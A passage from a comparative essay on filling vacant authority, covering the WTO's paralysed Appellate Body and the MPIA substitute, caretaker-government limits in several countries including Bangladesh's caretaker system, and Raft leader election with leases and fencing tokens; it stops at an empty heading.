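The Dispute Settlement Body normally adopts a panel's report unless every member, including the winner, agrees not to. The loser must then comply, and if it doesn't, the winner can get permission to retaliate, usually with extra tariffs. But the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending (*Arbitration in the WTO*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020). A losing state can therefore appeal to the empty Appellate Body and leave the report without legal force indefinitely, which diplomats call appealing "into the void". This restores the veto that losers had before 1995, when adopting a panel report required every member's consent.

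On 30 January 2026, a WTO panel ruled for China in a dispute with the United States over the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 US law that gives clean-energy projects bonus tax credits for using enough American-made materials. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the panel found these bonuses broke three WTO agreements. The United States called the panel's report a missed opportunity to deal with China's own industrial policies. On 24 February it appealed to the Appellate Body, and on the same day it blocked the proposal to fill that body's vacancies for the 95th time, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). Because the appeal could not be heard, China could not ask for permission to retaliate.

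Other governments do the same. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel, and the next month both sides appealed into the void. The EU, which regularly calls for the Appellate Body's return, said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to accept arbitration instead.

Counts of these appeals differ. Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* cites a WTO figure of 32 rulings as of April 2025, including 11 in cases against the United States and 2 in cases it had brought, which leaves 19 in disputes between other countries. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the head of the WTO's legal division gave a total of 25 in September 2026, with four in the past year. The larger figure may include appeals that were already waiting when the Appellate Body stopped work.

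Some governments have prepared to retaliate without the WTO's permission. The EU gave itself this power in 2021 for cases in which the loser appeals to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear appeals, and Brazil later announced a similar measure, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*. This restores some pressure to comply, but it also lets the winning state decide how much to retaliate.

### An appeal by agreement

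In April 2020 the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and fifteen other WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) as a stand-in for the Appellate Body. They did not need American consent, because Article 25 of the treaty on dispute settlement already lets the parties to a dispute choose arbitration. The losing party cannot block the award, because it does not need to be adopted. Both parties must accept it, and the ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

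The participants choose a pool of ten arbitrators by consensus. Three of the ten hear each appeal, and no two of them may have the same nationality. They are drawn by lot, as most of the Camerlengo's assistants are, so neither side can choose friendly judges for its own case. The WTO pays the arbitrators and lends them staff from divisions that do not usually advise panels.

| Step | Time limit |
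|---|---|
| The parties sign an appeal agreement for their dispute | 60 days after the panel is set up |
| A party asks the panel to suspend its work | At least 10 days before the report goes to all WTO members |
| A party appeals | 20 days after the suspension |
| The other party may add its own appeal | 5 more days |
| The arbitrators hold a hearing | Between days 30 and 45 of the appeal |
| The arbitrators issue their award | Day 90 |

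The suspension removes the case from the ordinary procedure before the losing side can appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear it. Signing the agreement early also matters, because neither side yet knows who will win.

Participants that join the arrangement make only a political promise to sign such an agreement in each future dispute with another participant. Okim and Akpamgbo worry that a state could refuse after weighing the strength of its case. This had not happened by March 2023. Participants had by then signed agreements on time in all eight disputes where the deadline had passed. Pauwelyn, who reports this, is not a neutral observer because he was one of the arbitrators in the first case.

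The founders said the arrangement would last only until the Appellate Body was "again fully functional". It has no other end date. The participants can change part of the pool of arbitrators from time to time, and an updated pool took effect in June 2025.

### The awards so far

The first appeal under Article 25 was between the EU and Türkiye, which does not belong to the arrangement. The EU had challenged Turkish rules on medicines, and Türkiye had challenged EU limits on steel imports. According to Pahis, both had seen confidential panel reports in the two cases when they agreed in March 2022 to arbitrate any appeals. Each presumably gave up the chance to block a ruling in one dispute by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body so that the other could not do the same in the other dispute. The arbitrators issued their award in the medicines case that July, 90 days after Türkiye appealed.

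The first award under the arrangement itself came in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The award took 74 days. The arbitrators overturned one of the panel's findings against Colombia and upheld the three others that Colombia had appealed. Colombia disagreed with parts of the result but said it would comply.

In July 2025 the arbitrators decided a case about China's enforcement of intellectual property rights. Chinese courts had been ordering patent owners not to sue over the same technology in other countries, with daily fines for those who disobeyed. The EU argued that this deprived European companies of their patent rights. The panel largely sided with China, but the EU appealed and the arbitrators reversed parts of the panel's decision. The WTO's intellectual property agreement requires members to "give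 effect" to it, and the arbitrators read this as also forbidding a member to frustrate the protection that other members give to patents.

That reading may well be sensible, since a patent is worth little if a foreign court can fine its owner for enforcing it. But the agreement doesn't explicitly state such a duty, and the United States could fairly ask how this differs from what it accused the Appellate Body of doing. The difference is probably that both parties had agreed in advance to let these arbitrators decide. In January 2025 the EU had also started a related case over Chinese courts setting worldwide patent royalties, and any appeal in it should go to the same pool of arbitrators.

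The arbitration arrangement had 61 members at the time of the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, counting the EU and its 27 states separately. Cambodia became the 62nd member that September, and the members together account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Non-members include the United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea.

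### Has the substitute made the vacancy easier to live with?

Two awards in six years is not many. The WTO's director-general argued in Yaoundé that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because the main benefit is the promise not to appeal into the void (WTO, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). Some evidence supports this. Costa Rica accepted a ruling in favour of Mexican avocados without appealing, and Canada settled with Australia over wine. Krzysztof Pelc has also found that participants impose fewer trade barriers on one another, according to WTO Plurilaterals. However, governments already inclined to follow the rules are the most likely to join, so the arrangement may not have caused the difference.

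A workable substitute could remove the pressure to restore the Appellate Body. The EU, China and Japan can now get binding rulings against one another, so filling the vacancy is less urgent for them than it was in 2019. IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025) records that when the United Kingdom joined the MPIA in June 2025, its government saw "no immediate prospect" of an end to the impasse. The participants might also hesitate to exchange arbitrators who keep to the 90-day limit for an Appellate Body that did not.

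The timing suggests that the arrangement has not been the main obstacle. When it began, the United States had already been blocking appointments for about three years, and Walker's talks had failed. In 2022 ministers promised a working dispute system by 2024, but they missed the deadline, and Trade β Blog has found no reported movement since December 2024. The Yaoundé conference produced nothing meaningful on reform, and a General Council meeting in October 2026 also ended without a decision (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

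Pressure would have to fall on the United States, and the arrangement hardly changes its position. If a participant wins a panel case against it, the United States can still appeal into the void, as it did against China in 2026. The vacancy also hurts the United States, because countries it sues can do the same, and it has brought more WTO complaints than any other member. So far it seems to consider that loss acceptable. It has freed itself from anyone else's final interpretation of the treaties for as long as the vacancy lasts, though it has not seized the power to interpret them.

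Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years. They hope that the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) will eventually cover every WTO member, in which case the interim substitute would become the Appellate Body's successor. They also conclude that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appellate review.

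### Which rulings do panels follow?

In IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023), the law professor Robert Howse reports that panels have continued to follow the Appellate Body's rulings much as they did before it closed. The United States had complained, among other things, that the Appellate Body treated its reports as precedent, but by closing it, the United States also removed the body best placed to change those precedents.

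The arbitrators have been more willing to depart from the Appellate Body's earlier reports. In the frozen fries case, they had to interpret "where appropriate" in a rule on the price information that an anti-dumping application must contain. They asked whether someone applying the normal rules of treaty interpretation could have reached Colombia's reading, not whether it was the best one. This is close to the approach the United States had argued for in the zeroing cases. The arbitrators also cited ten earlier Appellate Body reports, while the Appellate Body's own reports cited an average of 22.

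It is unclear how much authority this approach has. An award formally binds only the two parties, as did an Appellate Body report, but panels followed the Appellate Body partly because it would hear the next appeal. The arbitrators can hear appeals only between states that have agreed to the arbitration. A panel in an anti-dumping case between two such states has good reason to follow the frozen fries award, while a panel in a case against the United States could choose either approach, and nobody could correct it. The same clause could therefore come to mean different things depending on which states are in the dispute.

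Okim and Akpamgbo have the opposite concern, that later arbitrators will treat the awards as binding and that the members, who no longer vote on adoption, will be unable to object. This seems premature after two awards, and the members never had much chance of rejecting a report, since all of them had to agree to reject it.

### Panels with nobody above them

The panels still have plenty of work. Members brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). In the two years before the Yaoundé conference, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and resolved eight other disputes by agreement.

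Outside the arrangement, though, the losing government can stop a report from binding it. The report can still be useful in negotiations. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026. The two governments have repeatedly asked the other members to delay considering it, most recently until 17 December, while they look for a settlement. Türkiye can bargain knowing that it could appeal into the void if the talks fail.

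Mistakes by panels also go uncorrected. In the Indonesian steel case, the panel had to decide whether Indonesia can be held responsible for subsidies that China pays to factories in Indonesia. It ruled against the EU on this. In February 2026 the United States called the ruling wrong, the EU suggested that later panels should not rely on it, and China defended it. An appeal would have settled the point. Companies deciding where to build a steel plant now have an interpretation that no one has adopted or overturned.

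In October 2026 the members held an information session on several options, including making panel reports final. That change would end appeals into the void without filling any seats on the Appellate Body, and small countries would again get enforceable rulings against large ones. But each panel is formed for one dispute and then dissolves. If two panels read the same clause in opposite ways, only the members could choose between the readings, through a power of interpretation they have never used.

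## Caretaker governments and the limits of current business

Outside the arbitration arrangement, nobody stood in for the WTO's Appellate Body. National governments usually avoid such a gap by keeping ministers who have resigned or lost an election in office until new ministers replace them. In the meantime, the outgoing ministers may handle only current business, which broadly means routine and urgent matters. The limit to ordinary business during a papal vacancy is similar, but caretaker governments have tested theirs far more often, sometimes for more than a year at a time.

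### Why a resigned government has smaller powers

Belgian lawyers derive the limit on caretaker governments from two principles, according to the legal news site Lexgo's *Current business* (2010). Public services have to continue, so ministers cannot leave as soon as they resign. Ministers must also answer to parliament, but its strongest sanction is to force them out, and it cannot do that once they have resigned. As the French jurist Marcel Waline wrote in 1952, one does not kill the dead. A caretaker government should therefore avoid decisions for which parliament might want to dismiss it.

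Belgium recognises three kinds of current business. Routine matters, such as paying a pension under existing rules, come up regularly and raise no question of policy. Matters are urgent if delay would seriously harm essential interests of the country or of some group of citizens. Ministers may also complete important business that began before they resigned, if they had made all the policy choices by then. For example, a minister who had settled the route and budget of a railway before resigning could sign the last permit but could not change the route.

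In France, current business covers only routine and urgent matters, as explained in *Renforcer le contrôle du Parlement en période d'expédition des affaires courantes* (Balage El Mariky and Mazars, 2025), a report by two members of the National Assembly. A French minister who wants to finish an earlier project has to show that the last step is routine or cannot wait.

In Belgium the limit covers only powers that ministers exercise alone. Parliament can reject a bill, so Belgian lawyers generally accept that the limit doesn't apply to passing laws. It does apply to carrying them out, which ministers do without a vote. Belgium's Council of State, its highest administrative court, held in 1983 that a government should quickly adopt any decree without which a law already in force would have no effect. Since a 1989 ruling, such a decree must also be urgent, for example because the law sets a deadline,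 or qualify as routine or already under way.

### A decree on Algerian newspapers

The leading French case began with a law of 11 May 1946 that transferred the property of certain newspaper companies, mainly those that had kept publishing during the German occupation. The law left the rules for transfers in Algeria, then under French rule, to be set by decree. The head of France's provisional government resigned on 11 June. His ministers issued the decree on 17 June, two days before the Constituent Assembly elected his successor and six days before a new government took over.

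Two Algerian newspapers, *La Dépêche algérienne* and *L'Écho d'Oran*, challenged the decree together with a regional publishers' association. In April 1952 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled it because the ministers lacked the authority to make it. No statute limited them to current business, but the court relied on a "traditional principle of public law", which the outgoing head of government had himself acknowledged in a message to the Assembly.

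The judges accepted that current business can be defined broadly, because public services must continue. But this decree had to adapt the law to local conditions and set rules for every later transfer of property in Algeria. It involved real choices, and nobody had shown that it was urgent. A minister who signed a single transfer under existing rules would have had a much stronger legal position. The Belgian category of business under way would probably not have covered the decree either, since the choices about Algeria were still open when the government resigned.

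The court also noted that the head of government was acting as head of state in 1946, so the outgoing ministers' proposals did not need an independent person's signature. This made it more important to respect the limit. By the same reasoning, an interim authority that needs someone else's signature can probably be trusted with a little more power.

### Limits without a court

Australia relies on written caretaker conventions that courts do not enforce. They apply from the dissolution of the House of Representatives until the election result is clear or, if the government has lost, until the new one takes office. During this period ministers avoid making significant appointments, signing major contracts or making major policy decisions that would commit their successors. If an agency's director leaves during the campaign, a minister can appoint someone for a short term. If a contract can't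 wait, it can include a clause that lets the next government cancel it, or the minister can consult the opposition.

Caretaker limits do not apply to decisions taken shortly before they begin. In September 2014, two months before an election, the government of the state of Victoria signed a contract for a Melbourne motorway that the opposition had said it would abandon. The opposition won and cancelled the project, and the road was never built. The state's auditor-general put the cost at more than A$1.1 billion.

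New Zealand's *Cabinet Manual* sets different rules for the periods before and after it is clear who will form the next government. Before then, ministers postpone significant decisions, make temporary arrangements or consult the other parties. Once the next government is known but has not taken office, they must follow its wishes on any significant matter that cannot wait, even if they disagree. This rule came out of a currency crisis in July 1984. Robert Muldoon, who had just lost the election, refused to devalue the New Zealand dollar, although the incoming government wanted him to. He gave way within days, under pressure from his own colleagues. A rule that only required ministers to leave things as they were would have supported Muldoon, even though refusing to devalue was also a major decision.

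When a Dutch government resigns, the lower house of parliament goes through the pending business and votes on which matters to declare "controversial". It puts these on hold until there is a new government and continues with the rest. Ministers therefore do not decide alone what is too political to handle, but the list reflects what the current majority wants. Mark Rutte's government fell in July 2023 over asylum policy, yet the house kept a bill on distributing asylum seekers among municipalities off the list and passed it that October. The Senate approved it in January 2024, two months after an anti-immigration party had come first in an election.

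### How "urgent" grew in Belgium

On 26 April 2010 Belgium's king accepted the resignation of Prime Minister Yves Leterme. An election on 13 June put twelve parties into parliament, and the winning Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties disagreed about the economy and the future of the federal state. A new government took office on 6 December 2011. Guinness World Records' *Longest time without a government in peacetime* counts 541 days from the election, or 589 from the resignation.

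*Taking Care of Policy in Times of Crisis* (Brans, Pattyn and Bouckaert, 2016) examines what Leterme's ministers did during that time. Two short circulars set the rules. The first was only two pages long and went out on the day of the resignation. Ministers had to put most senior appointments on hold and take much smaller spending decisions than usual to the full cabinet. Without a new budget, departments received one-twelfth of the previous year's funding each month. The circulars defined an urgent matter only as one where delay might damage the nation's fundamental interests.

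At first the limits on current business were fairly restrictive. Lexgo reported that in the autumn of 2010 the government could not strengthen Belgium's military presence in Afghanistan, renew long-term plans for its cities or appoint a director for Fedasil, the agency that houses asylum seekers, which had lacked one since April. By the following spring the same ministers had taken the country to war and chosen a head for the central bank.

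| Date | Decision | Why it counted as current business |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2010 | Chairing the EU's Council of ministers | Preparations had begun before the resignation |
| March 2011 | Joining the air campaign in Libya | Parliament backed it almost unanimously |
| Spring 2011 | A new governor for the National Bank | Part of the reform of financial supervision after the crash |
| 19 May 2011 | The lower house passes a full budget for 2011 | Lenders and rating agencies needed reassurance |

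No Belgian caretaker government had ever obtained a full budget before. Part of the explanation is how long the gap lasted. A department can run on last year's budget for three months, but after a year that budget no longer matches what the department has to do, and some subsidies have run out. Outsiders also set deadlines that took no account of the coalition talks. The European Commission wanted plans to reduce the deficit, and Belgium treated its international obligations as business already under way.

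Even renewing an existing programme could be political. Ministers extended federal subsidies for crime-prevention workers in the cities while negotiators were considering whether to transfer the policy to the regions. Ending the subsidies would have been just as political, so neither choice left the matter untouched for the next government.

According to the *Rapport annuel 2012* (2012) of the Chambre des représentants, the lower house, the prime minister had to tell a committee of the chamber's leading members when he wanted to submit a government bill as current business, and the committee decided whether it qualified. This extra check was stricter than the law seems to require, since parliament could have voted down any bill it disliked. But the committee accepted bills on shipments of waste, ships in distress and timeshare contracts. The Chambre des représentants thinks the length of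 the crisis very probably explains why such varied bills counted as urgent. The timeshare bill, at least, matched an EU directive with a deadline in February 2011.

Ordinary members of parliament faced no such check. They introduced about 2,100 proposals and passed 67, far more activity than Belgian party discipline usually allows. People who worked in the system told Brans and colleagues that several of these proposals came from the caretaker ministers. Ministers had friendly members introduce them to save time and to avoid being accused of exceeding their powers.

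There is a good case for keeping the rules loose. Everyone Brans and colleagues interviewed thought the rules' main strength had been their brevity, which let ministers adapt to an unforeseen financial crisis. In March 2020, under another caretaker government, Belgium used the urgent category to take federal control of the response to Covid-19 (Société de législation comparée 2021). A fixed list written in advance could easily have left out a pandemic.

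But stretching the rules also made the vacancy easier to tolerate. Belgium put off dealing with pensions, energy and other long-term problems, and the most painful short-term consequences did not arrive until late 2011. By November lenders were charging Belgium 3.66 percentage points more than Germany for ten-year loans. No rule about caretaker governments required the parties to agree, but Brans and colleagues argue that the financial crisis and pressure from the EU forced them to.

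### What France learned in 2024

Before 2024, French governments under the 1958 constitution had rarely been caretakers for long. Prime Minister Gabriel Attal offered his resignation on 8 July 2024, after an election that left no party with a majority. President Macron accepted it on 16 July, and ministers were limited to current business for the next 67 days, until 21 September. Macron appointed Michel Barnier prime minister on 5 September, but the old ministers stayed on under him, with the same limits, until he had formed a government.

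The general secretariat of the government, which gives ministers legal advice, had prepared a note on 2 July. The note treated nearly all decisions about individuals as routine, except appointments at the government's discretion, such as prefects and ambassadors. It allowed general rules only if the state could not keep working without them. The Korean acting president's nominations raised a similar distinction about appointments, between completing somebody else's choice and making one's own.

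Ministers seem to have taken the advice seriously. They issued 340 decrees during the period, against 774 in the same weeks of 2023. Balage El Mariky and Mazars found no obvious breach, although the government used nine of the decrees to appoint ambassadors. The two also mention doubtful decisions about individuals, including new jobs for outgoing ministers' advisers and official approval for an anti-corruption group to take part in prosecutions. A court in Amiens accepted that ministers could still order surveillance of individuals.

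Attal had also been elected to parliament, and on 18 July he voted as a deputy for the Assembly's president. The next day he signed a decree on data for cyberdefence. The constitution bars a minister from sitting in parliament, so opponents argued that by voting he had stopped being a minister. They asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decree and order him to sign nothing more. The court refused that October. Its press release, *La règle d'incompatibilité entre le mandat de député et les fonctions* (2024), explains that the ban on holding both posts does not by itself affect a minister's power to act. If voting had ended his powers, France would have had no prime minister able to sign anything, the gap a caretaker government is supposed to prevent.

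Budgets raised a harder problem, because France's National Assembly cannot debate a new budget until it has voted on the previous year's accounts. If a caretaker government could not present those accounts, it would hold up its successor's budget. The SGG's *Note relative au PLF et PLFSS pour 2025* (2025) advised that a caretaker government could present them, since parliament would only be approving figures for money already spent.

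The Assembly brought Barnier down on 4 December, before it had passed a budget for 2025. His outgoing government then proposed a short "special law" to let the state keep collecting taxes and borrowing in the new year. The legal scholar Carpentier thinks this was the only option compatible with current business. When the government asked whether the law could also extend tax credits due to expire on 31 December, the Conseil d'État (2024) advised that it could not. People who relied on those credits had to wait for a full budget, even though almost nobody had decided to end the credits.

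### Courts or conventions?

A legal limit lets someone have a decision struck down, and the fear of that can restrain ministers long before a case begins. The secretariat's 2024 note rested on the case law that started with the Algerian newspapers. But a judgment can take years. The newspapers waited almost six, and a later government could have issued a similar decree within days.

Somebody must also be entitled to sue. The newspapers plainly had that right, because the decree threatened their property. But hardly anyone suffers a personal loss when a caretaker minister gives a good post to a friend, and since 2011 the Conseil d'État has refused to let French deputies and senators sue simply because they sit in parliament. Balage El Mariky and Mazars proposed letting the heads of both houses and of their committees challenge a caretaker government's decisions. A committee of the Assembly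 added the leaders of party groups and unanimously approved the bill in March 2025. The proposal is well justified, because parliament cannot dismiss a government that has already resigned, and in the summer of 2024 the Assembly held no sessions of questions to ministers.

Conventions work faster, because an Australian minister can telephone the opposition and settle a doubtful contract in an afternoon, and no one has to prove a breach afterwards. But this depends on both parties expecting to be in opposition again one day and wanting the same courtesy then. If a party hopes never to lose power, or fears prison when it does, a convention does little to restrain it.

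The legal route also depends on the judges keeping their posts when the government falls, so it is much weaker when the supreme interpreter's own seat is vacant.

### Bangladesh puts a retired chief justice in charge

Bangladesh's two main parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), did not trust each other to run an election while in government. The Awami League boycotted the vote of February 1996 and demanded a neutral caretaker government. The BNP government gave in, and parliament added the caretaker system to the constitution through the Thirteenth Amendment.

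When parliament dissolved, the government would hand over to a chief adviser and up to ten other advisers. They had to hold an election within ninety days. Until then, they could carry out only routine functions and make policy only when those functions required it. None could belong to a party, and all had to promise in writing not to stand in the election, which removed one of the main temptations to misuse an interim post.

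The amendment also set the order of candidates for chief adviser. The most recently retired chief justice came first, followed by the chief justice who had retired before him, and then retired judges of the Appellate Division, the top level of the Supreme Court. If none of them would serve, the President had to look for a citizen acceptable to the main parties, and could take the job himself only if that failed.

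Nobody could bargain over an order like that on the eve of an election. Former chief justices led the caretaker governments of 1996 and 2001, and both times the party that had just been in power lost. But a governing party could use the judges' dates of birth to work out years ahead who would be next. It could then change who that was by choosing whom to promote to chief justice or by moving the retirement age. Because a chief justice might later lead a caretaker government, parties also had a new reason to want a friend in the post and to distrust a stranger's rulings.

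### The retirement age and the crisis of 2006

Chief Justice K. M. Hasan retired in January 2004. In May the BNP government raised the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 65 to 67, which kept Hasan's successor on the bench until 2007. Under the old limit, the successor would have retired well before the BNP's term ended in October 2006 and would have been first in line to lead the caretaker government. The change left Hasan first in line instead. According to the Awami League, he had once held a post in the BNP.

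A higher retirement age is easy to defend on its own, since it keeps experienced judges, and this one applied to the whole court. Even without proof that the BNP wanted Hasan in particular, the opposition had good reason to believe it did. A caretaker whose only qualification is neutrality can't do much once half the country thinks he is partisan.

Deadly street fighting broke out as the handover approached, and Hasan declined the post. President Iajuddin Ahmed, whom the BNP had chosen, then appointed himself chief adviser on 29 October. Critics said he had not properly tried the other options. Four of his advisers resigned in December. In early January the Awami League withdrew from the election planned for 22 January 2007, partly because the voter roll contained millions of false or duplicate names.

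On 11 January, with the army's backing, the President declared a state of emergency and gave up the chief adviser's post. Fakhruddin Ahmed, a former central bank governor, took over, and his government stayed for almost two years instead of ninety days. It built a new voter roll with photographs, an improvement that needed more than three months. It also arrested the leaders of both main parties and separated the lower criminal courts from the civil service, a major reform that went beyond routine business. The election took place in December 2008, and the Awami League won easily.

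### Abolished in 2011, restored in 2025

In May 2011 the Appellate Division struck down the Thirteenth Amendment by four votes to three. The majority objected to unelected rule, even for three months, and to the way the prospect of the job damaged the judiciary. Its short order still allowed the next two elections to be held under a caretaker government and suggested that parliament could exclude judges from that government. The Awami League-dominated parliament abolished the whole system that June, more than a year before the judges released their full reasons.

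The Awami League, which had demanded caretaker governments in 1996, now ran elections itself, and the BNP wanted back the caretakers it had once resisted. The BNP boycotted the 2014 election, and the elections of 2018 and 2024 were also bitterly disputed. In August 2024 a mass uprising drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina out of the country. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus took over, but it was not a caretaker government of the 1996 kind.

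The Appellate Division agreed in August 2025 to hear the case again. Lawyers for the BNP, the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami and five prominent citizens argued it that autumn (Prothom Alo, *SC to deliver judgment on caretaker government appeal 20 Nov*, 2025). On 20 November, seven judges under Chief Justice Syed Refaat Ahmed unanimously overturned the 2011 judgment (News On AIR, *Bangladesh's SC Reinstates Non-party Caretaker Govt System For Conducting National Elections*, 2025). The attorney general said the elections held since the caretaker system was abolished had "dug the grave of democracy" (Prothom Alo, *Restoration of caretaker govt to put Bangladesh back on highway of democracy*, 2025).

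The court declared the old provisions "revived and reactivated" but applied them only from the fourteenth parliamentary election, leaving the thirteenth to Yunus's government. Khan (2025), in *Judicial Authority and Democratic Legitimacy*, finds this puzzling, since the judges had just held that the system was valid. One practical reason was that the ninety days run from the dissolution of parliament, which had happened more than a year earlier. Another was that a change of government weeks before the vote might have delayed it again. Deferring the provisions also spared the court some embarrassment, because Refaat Ahmed retired that December and was himself the last retired chief justice by the time of the election.

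The BNP won the thirteenth election on 12 February 2026. On the same day, voters backed the July Charter, a reform plan under which a committee drawn mainly from parliament would choose the chief adviser. The next election is due by early 2031. Unless parliament changes the text before then, the last retired chief justice will again be first in line for chief adviser, and the BNP will have had about five years to influence who that is.

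## How computer systems replace a failed or removed leader

Groups of computers often choose a new leader partly by chance, and only when the old one disappears, whereas politicians in Bangladesh could work out years ahead who would lead the next caretaker government. Because machines crash and cables break all the time, engineers have had to write rules that fill the post within a second and stop a former leader from acting on authority it has lost.

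### Why servers keep one leader

A bank keeps identical copies of its accounts on several servers so that it can stay open when one breaks down. Suppose an account holds $100 and two people each try to withdraw $80 at the same moment. If the servers handle the two requests in different orders, they approve different withdrawals and the copies no longer match.

The usual solution is a shared log, a numbered list of commands that every server carries out in the same order. One server, the leader, decides the order. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes Raft, a method for keeping such a log and replacing its leader.

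Under Raft, the leader writes each new command in its own log and sends it to the other servers, called followers. Once a majority of the servers have stored the entry, it is committed, meaning no later leader can change it. The leader waits until then to carry out the command and confirm it to the client. A group of five servers can keep working after losing any two.

### Terms, timeouts and votes

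The leader sends out regular signals called heartbeats, even when it has no new commands. Each follower runs a countdown that restarts with every heartbeat. If the countdown reaches zero, the follower treats the leader's post as vacant and becomes a candidate in an election to fill it. No one needs the power to declare a vacancy, so that power can't be abused. But the follower can be wrong, because a broken cable can block heartbeats from a leader that is still running normally.

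Raft makes this mistake harmless by dividing time into numbered terms. A candidate raises the term number by one, votes for itself and requests votes from the other servers. Each server has one vote per term and gives it to the first qualified candidate that requests it. To win, a candidate needs votes from more than half of the servers in the group, and servers that are down still count toward the group's size. Any two majorities share at least one server, and that server has only one vote, so a term can never have two leaders.

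Cardinals in a conclave count only those who are present, but servers can't safely do the same. If three servers lose contact with two others, they can't detect whether those two have crashed or are electing a leader of their own.

A server votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. Every committed entry is on a majority of the servers, so a candidate missing one cannot get enough votes to win. A new leader therefore starts with every entry that earlier leaders made final.

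No new entry can be committed until there is a leader. This resembles the rule that nothing be altered during a papal vacancy, except that the papal rule allows urgent business.

### A leader that is cut off

Take five servers, A to E, with A as the leader of term 7. A cable fault leaves A and B connected to each other but separates them from C, D and E.

1. A customer asks A to transfer $50. A and B store the command, but two servers out of five are not a majority, so A cannot commit it or confirm the payment.
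2. C, D and E stop receiving heartbeats. C's countdown ends first, and C stands for election in term 8. D and E vote for it, which gives it three votes out of five.
3. C commits new commands with D and E.
4. Engineers repair the cable. A sends a heartbeat marked with term 7, and the servers in term 8 refuse it and reply with the higher number. A becomes a follower.
5. C replaces the uncommitted $50 entry on A and B with its own entries. The customer, who never received a confirmation, has to ask again.

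For a while both A and C acted as leader, but only C could make anything final. A had lost that power before C won, because the old leader's authority ends when a majority starts choosing a successor. Once C, D and E had moved to term 8, they would have rejected A's commands even if the vote had been split and nobody had been elected.

If the fault had instead divided the servers into groups of two, two and one, no candidate could have won, and the system would have stopped until somebody repaired the fault. Raft's design allows such stoppages so that there are never rival leaders.

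### How long the gap lasts

Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-server group and measured how long the group went without one. To make the test hard, they gave the servers logs of different lengths, so some could not win an election, and had the leader send a heartbeat just before each crash, so the other servers' countdowns restarted together.

| Length of each server's countdown | Trials | Time without a leader |
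|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 milliseconds | 100 | Consistently more than 10 seconds |
| Random, 150–155 milliseconds | 1,000 | Median of 287 milliseconds |
| Random, 150–200 milliseconds | 1,000 | At most 513 milliseconds |
| Random, 12–24 milliseconds | 1,000 | Average of 35 milliseconds, at most 152 |

When all the servers wait equally long before seeking election, they become candidates at the same moment, vote for themselves and have to start again. Adding a few milliseconds of randomness to the waits usually lets one server ask for votes before the others become candidates. Very short waits replace a failed leader fastest, but they also trigger elections against leaders that are merely slow, so "In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm" recommends waits of 150 to 300 milliseconds.

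The designers of the Raft consensus algorithm first planned to rank the servers and have lower-ranked candidates give way to higher-ranked ones, much like the seniority rule for acting chief justices. But if the highest-ranked server failed, a lower-ranked one had to guess how long to wait for it, and becoming a candidate too soon could set the election back. They adjusted the ranking several times but kept finding new faults, so they abandoned it. Seniority works better among judges because people can usually find out whether the most senior one is alive and willing to serve.

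### Removing a leader on purpose

Administrators sometimes need to change which servers belong to the group, and the leader may be among those they want to remove. They can't safely switch to a new membership list in a single step, because the servers will not all switch at the same instant. If a group grows from three servers to five, two of the original three could elect one leader under the old list while the other three servers elect another under the new list.

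While its membership is changing, Raft requires a majority of the old group and a separate majority of the new one for every decision, much like the separate majorities at the Council of Constance. Ordinary work continues throughout. A departing leader stays on as a holdover to manage the change, but does not count itself towards the new group's majority, and steps down as soon as the new membership is committed.

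A removed server no longer receives the leader's heartbeats, so it keeps calling elections with ever higher term numbers, and each one would force the working leader to step down. The remaining servers prevent this by ignoring any vote request that arrives shortly after they have heard from a leader.

All this depends on the outgoing leader following the protocol. Raft quickly replaces a leader that stops sending heartbeats, but the followers cannot remove one that keeps sending them while it mishandles the log.

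### Leases and fencing tokens

A former leader may also control something outside the group, such as a file store that accepts commands from whoever is in charge. One safeguard is a lease, described in Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*, which is a permission that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. If the holder crashes, the lease expires and another program can take over.

But a lease relies on clocks, and its holder may not detect that it has expired. The documentation for etcd, a database that many systems use to coordinate their servers, gives the example of a program that freezes while its programming language clears unused memory. If the lease expires during the freeze, the program resumes from the same line and continues as if it still held the lease.

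To stop a program from writing data after it has lost its lease, engineers attach a higher number, called a fencing token, to each new lease. The software company Hazelcast gives an example and refers readers to Kleppmann's *How to do distributed locking* (2016) for the idea. One program receives token 1, freezes and loses its lease. A second program receives token 2 and starts writing to the store. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the store rejects the request because its token is lower.

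Canon law, by contrast, upholds what a bishop's deputy signs before learning of the bishop's death. This is workable because usually no rival official has signed a conflicting permit in the meantime. In a computer system, a second program may already be changing the same file, so accepting the old leader's late command could destroy that program's work.

A fencing token works even if nobody can find the former holder, because the store checks each token's number and can reject an old one wherever it comes from. The cardinals, by contrast, must have a dead pope's seal to destroy it. But the store rejects only numbers lower than the highest it has received, and during a vacancy the old token's number may still be the highest. Whoever removes the holder should therefore raise the number without waiting for a successor. Raft does this automatically, because the servers move to the new term when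 they vote.

### When a server is dishonest

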